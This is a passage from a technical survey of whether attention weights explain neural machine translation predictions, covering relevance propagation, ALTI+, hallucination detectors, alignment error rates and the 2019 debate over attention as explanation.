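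The noise test scores the source and the prefix on the same scale, but it uses variance, so a tenfold difference in how far the probability moves becomes a hundredfold difference in the scores. The noise is also small enough to make the test close to a gradient measure, so it too can miss the words behind a prediction the model is already almost certain of.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also set the weights on finalizing tokens to zero before choosing the highest-weighted source word. This lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 23.5 for the input word and from 47.7 to 39.3 for the output word. Adding their gradient-based weighting of heads lowered the rates further, to 22.1 and 38.5. The model therefore often gives its second-largest weight to the right source word, even when most of the weight goes to a finalizing token.

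Masking the end-of-sentence token makes the weights better alignments but arguably worse explanations. Suppose that when the model writes "gentlemen", it puts 0.90 of its attention weight on the end-of-sentence token, 0.06 on "Kollegen" and 0.04 on "Kolleginnen". After masking, "Kollegen" has the largest weight, and a human annotator would probably choose it too. But masking also removes the 0.90, which was the only sign that the model used little information from the source at this step.

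### Does attention "largely explain" predictions?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which says that attention weights fail at alignment but "largely explain model predictions". If we know which token has the near-zero value vector, we can infer from a large weight on it that this attention step added little from the source. Many apparent alignment errors therefore reflect something real about the model. But this inference requires the value vectors as well as the weights, and it doesn't identify which prefix word mattered. The paper uses gradients for that.

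The link to the predictions is also weaker than the title suggests. Most of the analysis concerns a single sentence, and the measurements over the full test set are correlations. The paper doesn't test whether moving the weight off a finalizing token changes the predicted word. The prediction can also still depend on the source when cross-attention in layer 5 contributes little, because the residual connection carries forward any source information the decoder took in at layers 1 to 4.

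Later work confirms part of the mechanism. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the decoder's existing vector each cross-attention step keeps. In almost every layer, this share was strongly correlated with the weight on the end-of-sentence token. However, some correlation is almost guaranteed once that token's value vector is near zero, because putting weight on it reduces what the other tokens add. The result shows how the layer works, but it can't show how much the final prediction depends on the source.

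### Relevance propagation in a Transformer

To measure how much each word contributes to a prediction, a method has to follow contributions through the whole network. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the prediction, dividing a fixed total of relevance among the source and prefix words. Its original rules were designed for image models and don't cover a Transformer's attention layers, so Voita and colleagues added rules for those.

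Their version counts only inputs that push a number up. If $z_i$ is what input $i$ adds to a neuron, its share of the neuron's relevance is

$$\frac{\max(0, z_i)}{\sum_j \max(0, z_j)}$$

apart from a constant term. Inputs that add 3, 1 and −2 get shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax, residual connections and the rescaling steps don't have the simple form this rule requires, so the method replaces them with linear approximations.

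At each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes to the encoder and the rest continues down the decoder. Suppose the predicted word starts with a relevance of 1. If the top layer sends 0.30 to the encoder and the next layer sends 0.35, the source receives 0.65 in total and the remaining 0.35 goes to the prefix embeddings. These shares depend on what the network computed for this sentence, whereas the shares in attention rollout are fixed.

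Voita and colleagues applied the method to English–French models and averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs of the same length. Replacing the prefix with part of an unrelated sentence sharply reduced the source's share, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long. The source's share was higher when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one. They suggest that the model's own translations are simpler and so easier to continue. Whatever the reason, an analysis based on forced decoding may make a model look more dependent on its prefix than it is in normal use.

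The source's share also rose with the amount of training data. Minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias by scoring complete translations generated by the model, raised it too, as did replacing 10 percent of the target words with random ones during training. These results support the idea that teacher forcing leads models to rely too much on the prefix.

Relevance propagation gave the source end-of-sentence token a larger total contribution than any other source position. This seems to contradict the account of finalizing tokens, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the token's value vector was almost zero. Differences in the models' languages and training data may partly explain this, but the two methods also measure different things. A value vector describes only what a token adds directly through cross-attention, while relevance propagation also includes the token's influence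 on the encoder's vectors for other words and on the attention weights. Voita and colleagues suggest that the last tokens may carry information about how far the model is from the end or about the sentence's tone. A token could convey this while adding nothing in cross-attention.

### ALTI+

Ferrando and colleagues took another approach, called ALTI+, which keeps the layer-by-layer multiplication of attention rollout but replaces the weights with measured contributions. It begins like the norm-based method, by writing the output of each attention step as a sum of vectors. The sum includes the residual connection and takes the rescaling into account. If $\tilde{y}$ is the output and $T_i$ is the vector that input $i$ adds, the method measures how close $T_i$ is to $\tilde{y}$:

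$$d_i = \lVert \tilde{y} - T_i \rVert_1, \qquad c_i = \frac{\max(0, \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - d_i)}{\sum_j \max(0, \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - d_j)}$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Unlike a norm, closeness takes direction into account. Suppose "left" adds (5, 0), "Yesterday" adds (−4, 1) and "she" adds (2, 2), so the output is (3, 3). The vector for "left" is the longest, but "Yesterday" cancels most of it. The distances from the output are 5 for "left", 9 for "Yesterday" and 2 for "she". The output has a size of 6, so the contributions are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and "she" contributes the most.

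In cross-attention, the residual connection carries everything the decoder already had, so its contribution is the prefix's share of that step. ALTI+ divides this share among the prefix words in proportion to their contributions in self-attention. In the step that predicts "sie" in "Gestern ging sie", suppose the cross-attention contributions are 0.30 for "she", 0.08 for "left", 0.02 for "Yesterday" and 0.60 for the residual connection. If the self-attention contributions are 0.75 for "ging" and 0.25 for "Gestern", these two words score 0.45 and 0.15 in this layer. All five word scores add up to 1, so source words can be compared with prefix words, which the two sets of attention weights don't allow. Here, "ging" counts for more than "she".

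The last step combines the layers. The relevance of the source words at layer $l$ has two parts:

$$R^{l} = C^{l}_{\text{prefix}}\, R^{l-1} + C^{l}_{\text{source}}\, C^{\text{enc}}$$

The first term is the source information that the decoder's prefix vectors already contained from the layers below. The second is the source information added by cross-attention in this layer, traced back through the encoder to individual source words. In a two-layer decoder where the prefix's share is 0.6 in each layer, the source's total share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the prefix's share is 0.9, the source's total share is only 0.19. Rollout, with its fixed half-and-half split, would give 0.75 in both cases.

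In layer 5 of the German–English model, the contributions from cross-attention gave an alignment error rate of 38.8 for the output word, compared with 41.4 for norms. This is about as good as masking and head weighting together, and it doesn't require identifying the finalizing tokens first, because their contributions are almost zero.

The encoder results matter for every method that attributes an encoder vector to a single word. On average, a source word contributed 41 percent of its own final encoder vector in the German–English model and just over 47 percent in a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, so more than half came from other words. By this measure, even a weight of 1 on the vector for "she" would pass on information mostly from the rest of the sentence.

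In a Spanish–English example, ALTI+ also picked out plausible links within the translation: "for" depended on "thanks", "Williams" on "Mr." and "into" on "introducing". Over a larger test set, the source contributed much less when the multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the other direction. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that a prefix in a language with little training data disturbs the model much as a corrupted prefix does, but they did not test this.

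ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward networks and the final softmax over the vocabulary. Because it omits the softmax, its scores explain the decoder's last vector, not the choice of a particular word. Its scores at step 1 are therefore the same for "gestern" and "sie", as attention weights are, whereas relevance propagation and gradients can give different scores for each word.

The method also extends to language models that translate. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) uses the original version, ALTI, to measure how much each part of the prompt, including example translations, contributes alongside the source and the words generated so far. These models have no cross-attention, so each layer needs only one table of contributions.

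### Detecting hallucinated translations

If a hallucinated translation is unrelated to the source sentence, the source's contribution should be low. Ferrando and colleagues found a low contribution when they provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, but errors that a model makes without such interference are a harder test.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used 3,415 human-labelled German–English translations, including 323 hallucinations. For each translation, they averaged the source's total ALTI+ contribution over all target tokens. They compared this with a simple baseline, the average log-probability the model assigned to its own words.

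The table shows AUC and precision. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
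|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

Source contribution is very good at finding translations that are entirely unrelated to the source, about as good as LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences across languages. When all kinds of hallucinations are included, it is no better than log-probability. A precision of 12.5 percent is barely above the 9.5 percent expected from flagging translations at random.

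Averaging the source's contribution over the whole translation probably makes a few invented tokens hard to detect, as Dale and colleagues point out. Suppose the source normally contributes 0.6 to each token, but only 0.2 to tokens the model has made up. A translation with 5 invented tokens out of 20 averages 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from the normal 0.6, while a completely invented translation averages 0.2.

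They also used the score to repair translations. For 200 sentences, they generated alternatives by running the model with random parts switched off, then picked the alternative with the highest source contribution. Human annotators judged 49 percent of the results correct, up from 20 percent for the original translations. The share of hallucinations fell by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, roughly the same as with COMET-QE, an external model trained to judge translation quality. The score is evidently useful for whole sentences, but these results don't show that it divides the credit correctly between individual words.

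Attention weights can also be used to detect hallucinations. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) calculated each source token's share of the last layer's cross-attention, averaged over all heads and decoding steps. They then measured how far these shares were from an even split, or from the shares found in good translations. For instance, shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 are 0.45 away from an even split, because that much attention would have to move to make them equal. On the same German–English data, this method outperformed all earlier detectors that used only the translation model.

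The result didn't carry over to other languages. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on 18 translation directions with a multilingual model, and the attention-based detector performed close to chance. Log-probability was the most consistent of the detectors that use only the model's internals. ALTI+ did best at finding omissions, when the researchers reversed the calculation to measure how much the translation used each source token. The researchers treat the attention detector's failure as a warning against confusing attention with attribution. That is probably right, but the detector also needs a stock of good translations for comparison, which is hard to get for some of these languages. The samples are also fairly small, with 145 to 197 examples per direction according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which used the same benchmark.

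The choice of layer may also matter. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) applied the attention detector to all six decoder layers of the German–English model. The useful signal was concentrated in the layers they label L1 to L4, while the L5 signal pointed in the wrong direction for subtler kinds of hallucination. They conclude that the method works when the model disengages from the source, but has a basic limitation when the error arises after the attention step.

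Hallucinations don't always have a low source contribution. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling words, changing their capitalisation or inserting a token at the start of the source sentence. Using relevance propagation, they found that the source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations, by about 0.1. The end-of-sentence token received a similar share of the source contribution in both, 10.8 percent in hallucinations and 11.2 percent in normal translations, so its share didn't help identify hallucinations.

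The pattern within the source did change. When hallucinating, the model relied on a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, and kept relying on the same ones from step to step. A source share of 0.7 could therefore mean that the model was translating the sentence, or that it kept relying on the first two words. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German–English results, since the two studies used different models, attribution methods and kinds of hallucination. But interpreting the total contribution requires knowing which source tokens it comes from.

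Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these patterns and tested it on hallucinations that occurred without any tampering. The classifier's AUC was 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese with features computed from relevance propagation, but 70.1 and 68.6 with the same features computed from attention weights. The attention version averaged the weights over all heads, which may account for some of the gap, since a few well-chosen heads can be much more informative than the average.

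## Whether attention matches word alignment

Researchers usually test attention in translation models by converting the weights into word alignments and comparing these with alignments drawn by people. Recurrent models do fairly well. Transformers do badly unless the weights come from the right layer, and models trained to align words do best. How much these results matter for explanation depends on whether the model chose each target word because of the source word it translates.

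### From weights to links

Attention spreads its weight over the whole source sentence, while an alignment either links two words or doesn't. The standard conversion keeps only the largest weight:

$$A_{t,i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = \arg\max_{j} \alpha_{t,j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the weights for "sie" are 0.6 on "she", 0.3 on "left" and 0.1 on "Yesterday", the rule links "sie" to "she" and drops the rest. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would produce the same link. The rule gives every target word exactly one link, so it misses one of the source words when a target word translates two, and it still adds a link when a target word translates none.

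Many papers train a second model in the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links, which can change the result a great deal. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) extracted links from the attention of two large Transformers, one for each direction between German and English. About 32 percent of each model's links were correct. After merging, 94 percent were correct, but the merged set found 30 percent of the human links instead of 35. Merged links are also worse as explanations, because they depend partly on a model that had no role in the translation.

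Alignment became the standard test largely for historical reasons. According to Li, statistical translation systems used it to break the task of translating a sentence into translating its parts, and the idea then inspired attention. Researchers therefore already had alignment tools and annotated sentences, including 508 German–English pairs from the European Parliament that most of the studies below use. Alignments also have practical uses, such as transferring hyperlinks and formatting to a translation.

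These comparisons most often use GIZA++ and fast_align. Both tools learn which words correspond from how often they occur together in a large collection of translated sentences. They have an advantage over attention because they use both full sentences, whereas a decoder computes its attention weights before it generates the target word.

### Recurrent models

Luong and colleagues were the first to measure attention alignments over a whole test set. They made English–German models reproduce the human translations of its 508 sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100, the alignment error rate was 39 for global attention with the location function, 36 for local attention with a predicted position, and 34 for local attention that assumes parallel word order. The Berkeley Aligner, a statistical tool that can link one word to several, scored 32.

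Only one of these seemingly favorable results tests the relevance score. For the two local models, Luong and colleagues assigned the weights to the word the decoder had just taken in. They assigned the weights to the word the decoder was about to predict only for the location model, which had the highest error rate.

In a larger comparison, Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, checked how often the largest attention weight in recurrent models fell on the source word that fast_align had chosen. The two agreed 72 to 78 percent of the time for five of the six translation directions tested, including English to German, but only 14.9 percent of the time for German to English. In the example they show, every link is off by one position.

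Errors by fast_align can't explain this gap, since the same tool agreed well with attention in the opposite direction. The German–English model also translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. Each annotation may contain enough information about neighbouring words for the decoder to use the annotation one position away. The weights would then correctly show which vector the decoder used, but a heat map would highlight the wrong word.

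Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, asked whether such mismatches are errors at all. They trained two German–English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. One fed the outcome of each attention step into the next, and the other did not. The first had an alignment error rate of 37 and a BLEU score of 27.2 on the annotated sentences, while the second had 60 and 23.9. GIZA++ had an error rate of 31. The model whose attention was closer to the human alignments also translated better, but these figures alone don't establish that attention should follow human alignments as closely as possible.

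The results for individual parts of speech complicate that conclusion. In the better model, 68 percent of the attention weight for nouns fell on source words that annotators had linked to them, compared with 49 percent for verbs. The figure was 73 percent for numbers and 45 percent for pronouns. Verbs had only slightly more linked source words than nouns (1.2 on average, against 1.1), so the number of links doesn't explain the difference. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns.

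Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to words that could plausibly help translate them. Adverbs, including negation, received 16 percent of it, and auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects received 9 percent each. A subject can determine whether the English verb should be "leave" or "leaves", even though no annotator would align the subject with the verb. Ghader and Monz conclude that attention to these words is necessary for translating verbs.

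The evidence shows that the model can translate verbs well when much of the weight is on other words, but not that this weight helps. The target prefix may make verbs easier to predict. Punctuation also received 14 percent of the remaining weight for verbs and 16 percent for nouns, which is harder to interpret as useful context. The encoder read the source in only one direction, so each vector lacked information about the words on one side. A model with a bidirectional encoder might put less weight on those words.

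### Transformers

In their 2019 paper on word alignment, Li and colleagues report that attention in a Transformer with several layers may almost fail to capture alignment. They summed the heads in each layer and measured the error rate of every layer in a six-layer model. Garg and colleagues did much the same with their own six-layer model, averaging the heads. The German–English results look contradictory:

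| Layer | Li and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 91.0 |
| 3 | 56.7 | 94.5 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 82.4 | 32.6 |
| 6 (top) | 94.0 | 56.3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the upper layers capture more complicated relationships than links between single words. A simpler explanation is that the two papers assign the weights to different target words. Garg and colleagues assign them to the word the decoder is about to predict. Li and colleagues seem to assign them to the word the decoder has just taken in, since in their notation the decoder's lowest vector is the embedding of the word to be aligned. Lower layers tend to align with the input word and upper layers with the output word, so this difference would account for most of the pattern. The top layer's error rate of 94 may then mean only that its weights correspond to the next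 word.

Even the best layer in the 2019 paper did poorly on German–English, so the choice of reading doesn't explain everything. Its error rate of 54.0 was slightly worse than the 53.0 that the researchers got without a translation model, by linking words that occur together in translated sentences more often than chance. On Chinese–English, the best layer had an error rate of 45.2, compared with 65.7 for this baseline.

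Prediction difference, which measures how much the probability of the target word falls when a source word is removed, gave better links from the same models:

| Method | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, average of all layers | 56.4 | 74.6 |
| Attention, best layer | 45.2 | 54.0 |
| Prediction difference | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| fast_align | 36.6 | 26.6 |

Li and colleagues divided the target words into two groups to find out why a good translation model aligns worse than fast_align. A target word is source-driven if removing some source word lowers its probability more than removing any prefix word does, and prefix-driven if the reverse is true. On Chinese–English, prediction difference had an error rate of 33.0 for source-driven words, close to fast_align's 31.0. For prefix-driven words, its error rate was 63.3, compared with 50.8 for fast_align.

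The comparison is slightly circular, because prediction difference defines both the groups and the links. But fast_align, which does not use the translation model, also did much worse on the prefix-driven words, so these words must be harder to align in general. For example, in the translation "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", "a" has no counterpart in the Chinese. When restricted to source words, prediction difference linked it to the Chinese word for "navigator". When the prefix was included, the highest-scoring word was "is".

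Ding and colleagues, in their 2019 study of saliency, used the weighted gradient instead, averaged over 30 noisy copies of each sentence. This lowered the German–English error rate for all three types of model they tried, including a convolutional one, which combines information from fixed windows of neighbouring words:

| Model | Attention | Smoothed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 27.3 |
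| Recurrent | 42.8 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 36.4 |

The noise was essential for the Transformer, where the same gradients without noise had an error rate of 77.7. Adding noise to the attention calculation instead made little difference, giving an error rate of 55.8. When the models produced their own translations, smoothed gradients still did much better than attention, although Ding and colleagues had to use links from automatic aligners as the reference.

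The Transformer comparison by Ding and colleagues probably exaggerates the advantage of gradients. They took the attention weights from the final layer, which was far worse than the one below it in the results of Garg and colleagues. After merging both directions, Ding and colleagues report alignment error rates of 42.3 for attention and 29.0 for smoothed gradients, while the fifth layer of Garg and colleagues' Transformer reached 32.6. The models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a better choice of layer might have closed most of the gap.

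Concentrated attention does not guarantee good links, because it can fall on the wrong word. Ghader and Monz found that attention for nouns was closer to human links when it was more concentrated. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) reports a similar tendency in T5 models, but gives only plots, not numerical values, for the agreement with fast_align. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, however, the Transformer's attention was more concentrated than the convolutional model's but had a much higher error rate.

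### Training attention to align

If attention doesn't produce good alignments by itself, researchers can train it to. In 2016, Lemao Liu and colleagues and, separately, Haitao Mi and colleagues trained the attention of recurrent models on links from statistical aligners. Garg and colleagues later applied the idea to Transformers, with a training objective that has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{translate}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} G_{t,i} \log \alpha_{t,i}$$

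The first part is the usual penalty for giving the correct target word a low probability. The second penalises low attention weights on linked source words. $G_{t,i}$ is 1 if $x_i$ is the only source word linked to $y_t$. If $y_t$ is linked to several source words, each gets an equal share of the 1. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two parts, and the best value was 0.05. If a target word has one link, raising the weight on that source word from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the alignment penalty from 0.51 to 0.11, whether or not the source word matters to the prediction.

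Garg and colleagues report that supervised attention improved recurrent translation noticeably when training data were scarce, but only modestly with millions of sentence pairs. Ghader and Monz think this supervision helps with nouns but makes the model lose useful information about verbs. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not train a supervised model to check.

Thomas Zenkel and colleagues (2019) added an attention layer on top of a Transformer, without using an external aligner, and adjusted the layer's weights directly to make the known target word $y_t$ more likely. The merged German–English links had an error rate of 21.2, about the same as GIZA++. Unlike ordinary attention weights, these weights depend on $y_t$, but they were not part of the computation that originally chose the word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say that dedicated alignment layers treat alignment as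 an additional prediction task, whereas ordinary attention produces it as a by-product.

Garg and colleagues supervised one existing attention head in the fifth of six layers. They first trained it on links from that layer's own average attention, and later on links from GIZA++. They also gave the decoder the whole target sentence when computing the alignment. This requires a second decoder pass, because a model can't learn to predict the next word if that word is already in its input.

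| Source of the German–English links | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Fifth-layer attention, ordinary training | 32.6 |
| One head trained on those links | 25.4 |
| The same, with the whole target sentence visible | 20.2 |
| The same, trained on GIZA++ links instead | 16.0 |
| GIZA++ itself | 18.9 |

Translation quality did not suffer. In a larger German–English model, BLEU was 33.1 both with ordinary training and with the best alignment training.

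The improvement in alignment doesn't show that the weights explain the predictions better. The best links come from a separate pass that takes the full target sentence as input, so they can't be the weights that led to any word choice in the translation. Even without that pass, the model can use its other heads to translate. Garg and colleagues say they supervised only one head to leave the model this flexibility. The supervised head could therefore align words very well while contributing little to the translation.

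The case for supervised attention is stronger in a recurrent model with a single context vector. Changing the weights there changes what the decoder receives, so the model has to learn to translate from the annotation of the linked word. But when the model translates a verb, information about its subject still has to reach the decoder, and it can do so through the annotation or the decoder state without being visible in the attention weights. The heat map would therefore look cleaner but be no more complete, and it would describe the retrained model instead of the original.

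An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how training on alignment links can mislead. They trained a small aligner on the vectors of a finished Transformer, using links from fast_align as the correct answers. On human translations from Chinese, this aligner had an error rate of 38.9, against 41.8 for prediction difference. On the Transformer's own translations of 200 sentences, which they annotated, prediction difference had an error rate of 20.4, fast_align 25.2 and the trained aligner 29.8. Li and colleagues warn that such an aligner takes on the characteristics of fast_align, which could bias any conclusions about the network. Ferrando and Costa-jussà similarly consider methods that add trainable parameters or use external links less interesting for interpreting the model.

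The evidence so far shows that alignment training makes attention more plausible, but not that it makes attention more faithful. Error rates and BLEU scores don't measure faithfulness. A test that did would check whether removing the linked source word, or moving weight away from it, lowers the probability of the target word more after the training than before.

### What alignment error can show

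The performance of GIZA++ is a reason not to use the alignment error rate to measure faithfulness. GIZA++ never runs the translation model, so it gives a sentence pair the same links whichever model is being explained. Yet it has a lower error rate than attention from any of the ordinarily trained models above. If a lower error rate meant a more faithful explanation, GIZA++ would explain all these models better than their own attention does, even if they relied on different words.

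A high alignment error rate doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. In one of the sentences studied by Ding and colleagues, the German word "nur" ("only") has no counterpart in the English translation, but the gradient norm gave it a high score for the target word "should". The weighted gradient was strongly negative, suggesting that "nur" made "should" less likely. A complete explanation of the prediction ought to include such an effect, but an annotator has no reason to link the two words, so a link between them counts as an error.

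The error rate also excludes target words without links, which are among the words most likely to depend on the prefix. Even when a prefix-driven word has a link, the test checks only which source word a method picked, not whether it detected the prefix's influence.

The error rate is still useful for names, numbers and other words that the model can get almost only from the source. Comparing attention with alignments also revealed problems such as the displaced German–English attention.

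Links can also give some indication of whether a translation will succeed. Li and colleagues had a Chinese–English model predict each word of a human translation from the correct prefix. Its first choice was wrong 35 percent of the time when prediction difference had found the right link, and 49 percent when it hadn't. The gap was larger for source-driven words (19 points) than for prefix-driven ones (11 points). This is only a correlation, and difficult words could cause both kinds of error. The result is also for prediction difference, and attention may not show the same relationship.

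A translation model's encoder can contain information about which words correspond even if cross-attention doesn't show it clearly. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) used only the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation model. It ran the source sentence and its translation through the encoder separately and linked words whose vectors were similar. Without any training on alignments, the error rate was 17.7 for English–German and 6.8 for English–French. But the method needs the finished translation as an input, so it can't identify which source words influenced the decoder as it generated the translation.

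The same paper found that the error rate can be misleading even for practical uses of alignment. The aligner AccAlign, built on a model that compares sentences across languages, had a lower error rate than TransAlign for German (16.4 against 17.7). Yet TransAlign did 2.2 points better when the researchers used the links to transfer labels from an English translation back to the German original. Ebing and colleagues attribute this to the error rate weighting all words equally, whereas labels mostly apply to names and other content words. When they left out function words, TransAlign had the lowest error rate for six of the eight language pairs, up from four.

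Ding and colleagues advise against using alignment as a benchmark for gradient methods, even though their own method did well on it. Human word alignments are ambiguous, and an error could come from the model, the explanation method or the annotation. Ding and colleagues suggest simpler tasks with a clear correct answer, such as subject-verb agreement, where the experimenter knows which word should determine the verb's form. However, a model might still get the form right by relying on a different word.

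## Whether attention counts as explanation

Comparing attention weights with human alignments can't show whether a model chose a word because of those weights. A more direct test is to replace the weights inside a trained model with different ones, called counterfactual weights, and check whether it still makes the same prediction. The test comes from research on text classifiers, where it set off a dispute in 2019. Translation models depend on attention much more than these classifiers do, so the results don't carry over directly.

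### Attention in text classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this in recurrent models that classified texts, answered questions about a passage, or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

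"Attention is not Explanation" uses Kendall's tau to compare how attention weights, gradients and word removal rank the words in a text. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. On IMDB film reviews, the average tau between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, so the two agreed on roughly 69 percent of pairs. The average tau between attention weights and word removal was about 0.30. For forum posts about either baseball or hockey, the average tau between attention weights and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

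The encoder seems to cause much of the mismatch. With an encoder that processes each word separately, tau on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. Noise in the ranking of the many irrelevant words in long reviews may also lower the correlation. But the same noise should affect gradients and removal, which agreed with each other better than either did with attention on all but one dataset.

The counterfactual weights gave more striking results. One model was almost certain that a film review was negative, with a large weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Shuffling the weights of this review at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. In simplified form, the search was

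$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for the original weights, $\alpha'$ for the alternatives and $\hat{y}$ for the output. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output probabilities, and the limit $\epsilon$ on this change was 0.01 for text classification. For many texts, the search found alternatives with a JSD close to the maximum. One exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital notes, where moving attention changed the positive predictions, probably because they depended on a few words that strongly indicate the disease.

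Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that attention combines, regardless of which words those vectors represent. In trained classifiers, they set weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. One classifier sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics. In 8.7 percent of cases, erasing its largest weight changed the decision but erasing a random weight did not. The reverse happened in 1.3 percent of cases, and neither erasure changed the decision in 89.6 percent.

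They then erased weights from largest to smallest until the model's decision changed, and repeated the test with other orders. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight required fewer erasures for most test texts than ordering by the weights themselves. In models without an encoder, ordering by attention weight did about as well as ordering by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and that nobody should treat it as a justification for a decision.

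### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but objected to their counterfactual test. They argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second set of weights with the same output does not refute the first. A film-review classifier reduces an average of 179 tokens to a single number, which many combinations of weights can produce. The attention component also learned its weights together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements.

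Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One checks whether a model needs attention at all by training it with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, barely changed (0.964 with learned weights, 0.960 with equal ones). They concluded that this dataset could not settle the question, because attention is "not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the same model from different random starting points to measure how much its attention weights vary by chance. For notes without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace seemed less remarkable.

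The third test trains an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible:

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The subscripts stand for the adversary ($a$) and the original model ($b$). KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much training rewards the difference. The fourth test uses weights from different sources to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. If the adversary's weights were just as good at picking out the words that matter, the simple network should do just as well with them. The F1 scores were:

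| Weights guiding the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. However, the simple network learns the task from the correct labels, so the test shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task. It can't show that the original model based its predictions on those words.

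They also concede that successful adversaries exist. On IMDB, one matched the original model's F1 score even though its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. They think this should concern anyone who treats attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. But an adversary is a different model, and two models can reach the same prediction from different words, so the adversary's existence doesn't show that the original weights misdescribe the original model.

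### Why translation may differ

Jain and Wallace left translation for future work, saying that interpretability was more often a consideration in classification. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the classifier results don't apply to translation because attention does a different job there. In a classifier with a single input text, the energy of a word depends only on its own encoder vector, while in translation it also depends on the decoder's state:

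$$e_i = u^{\top} \tanh(W h_i + b) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad e_{t,i} = v^{\top} \tanh(W [s_t ; h_i])$$

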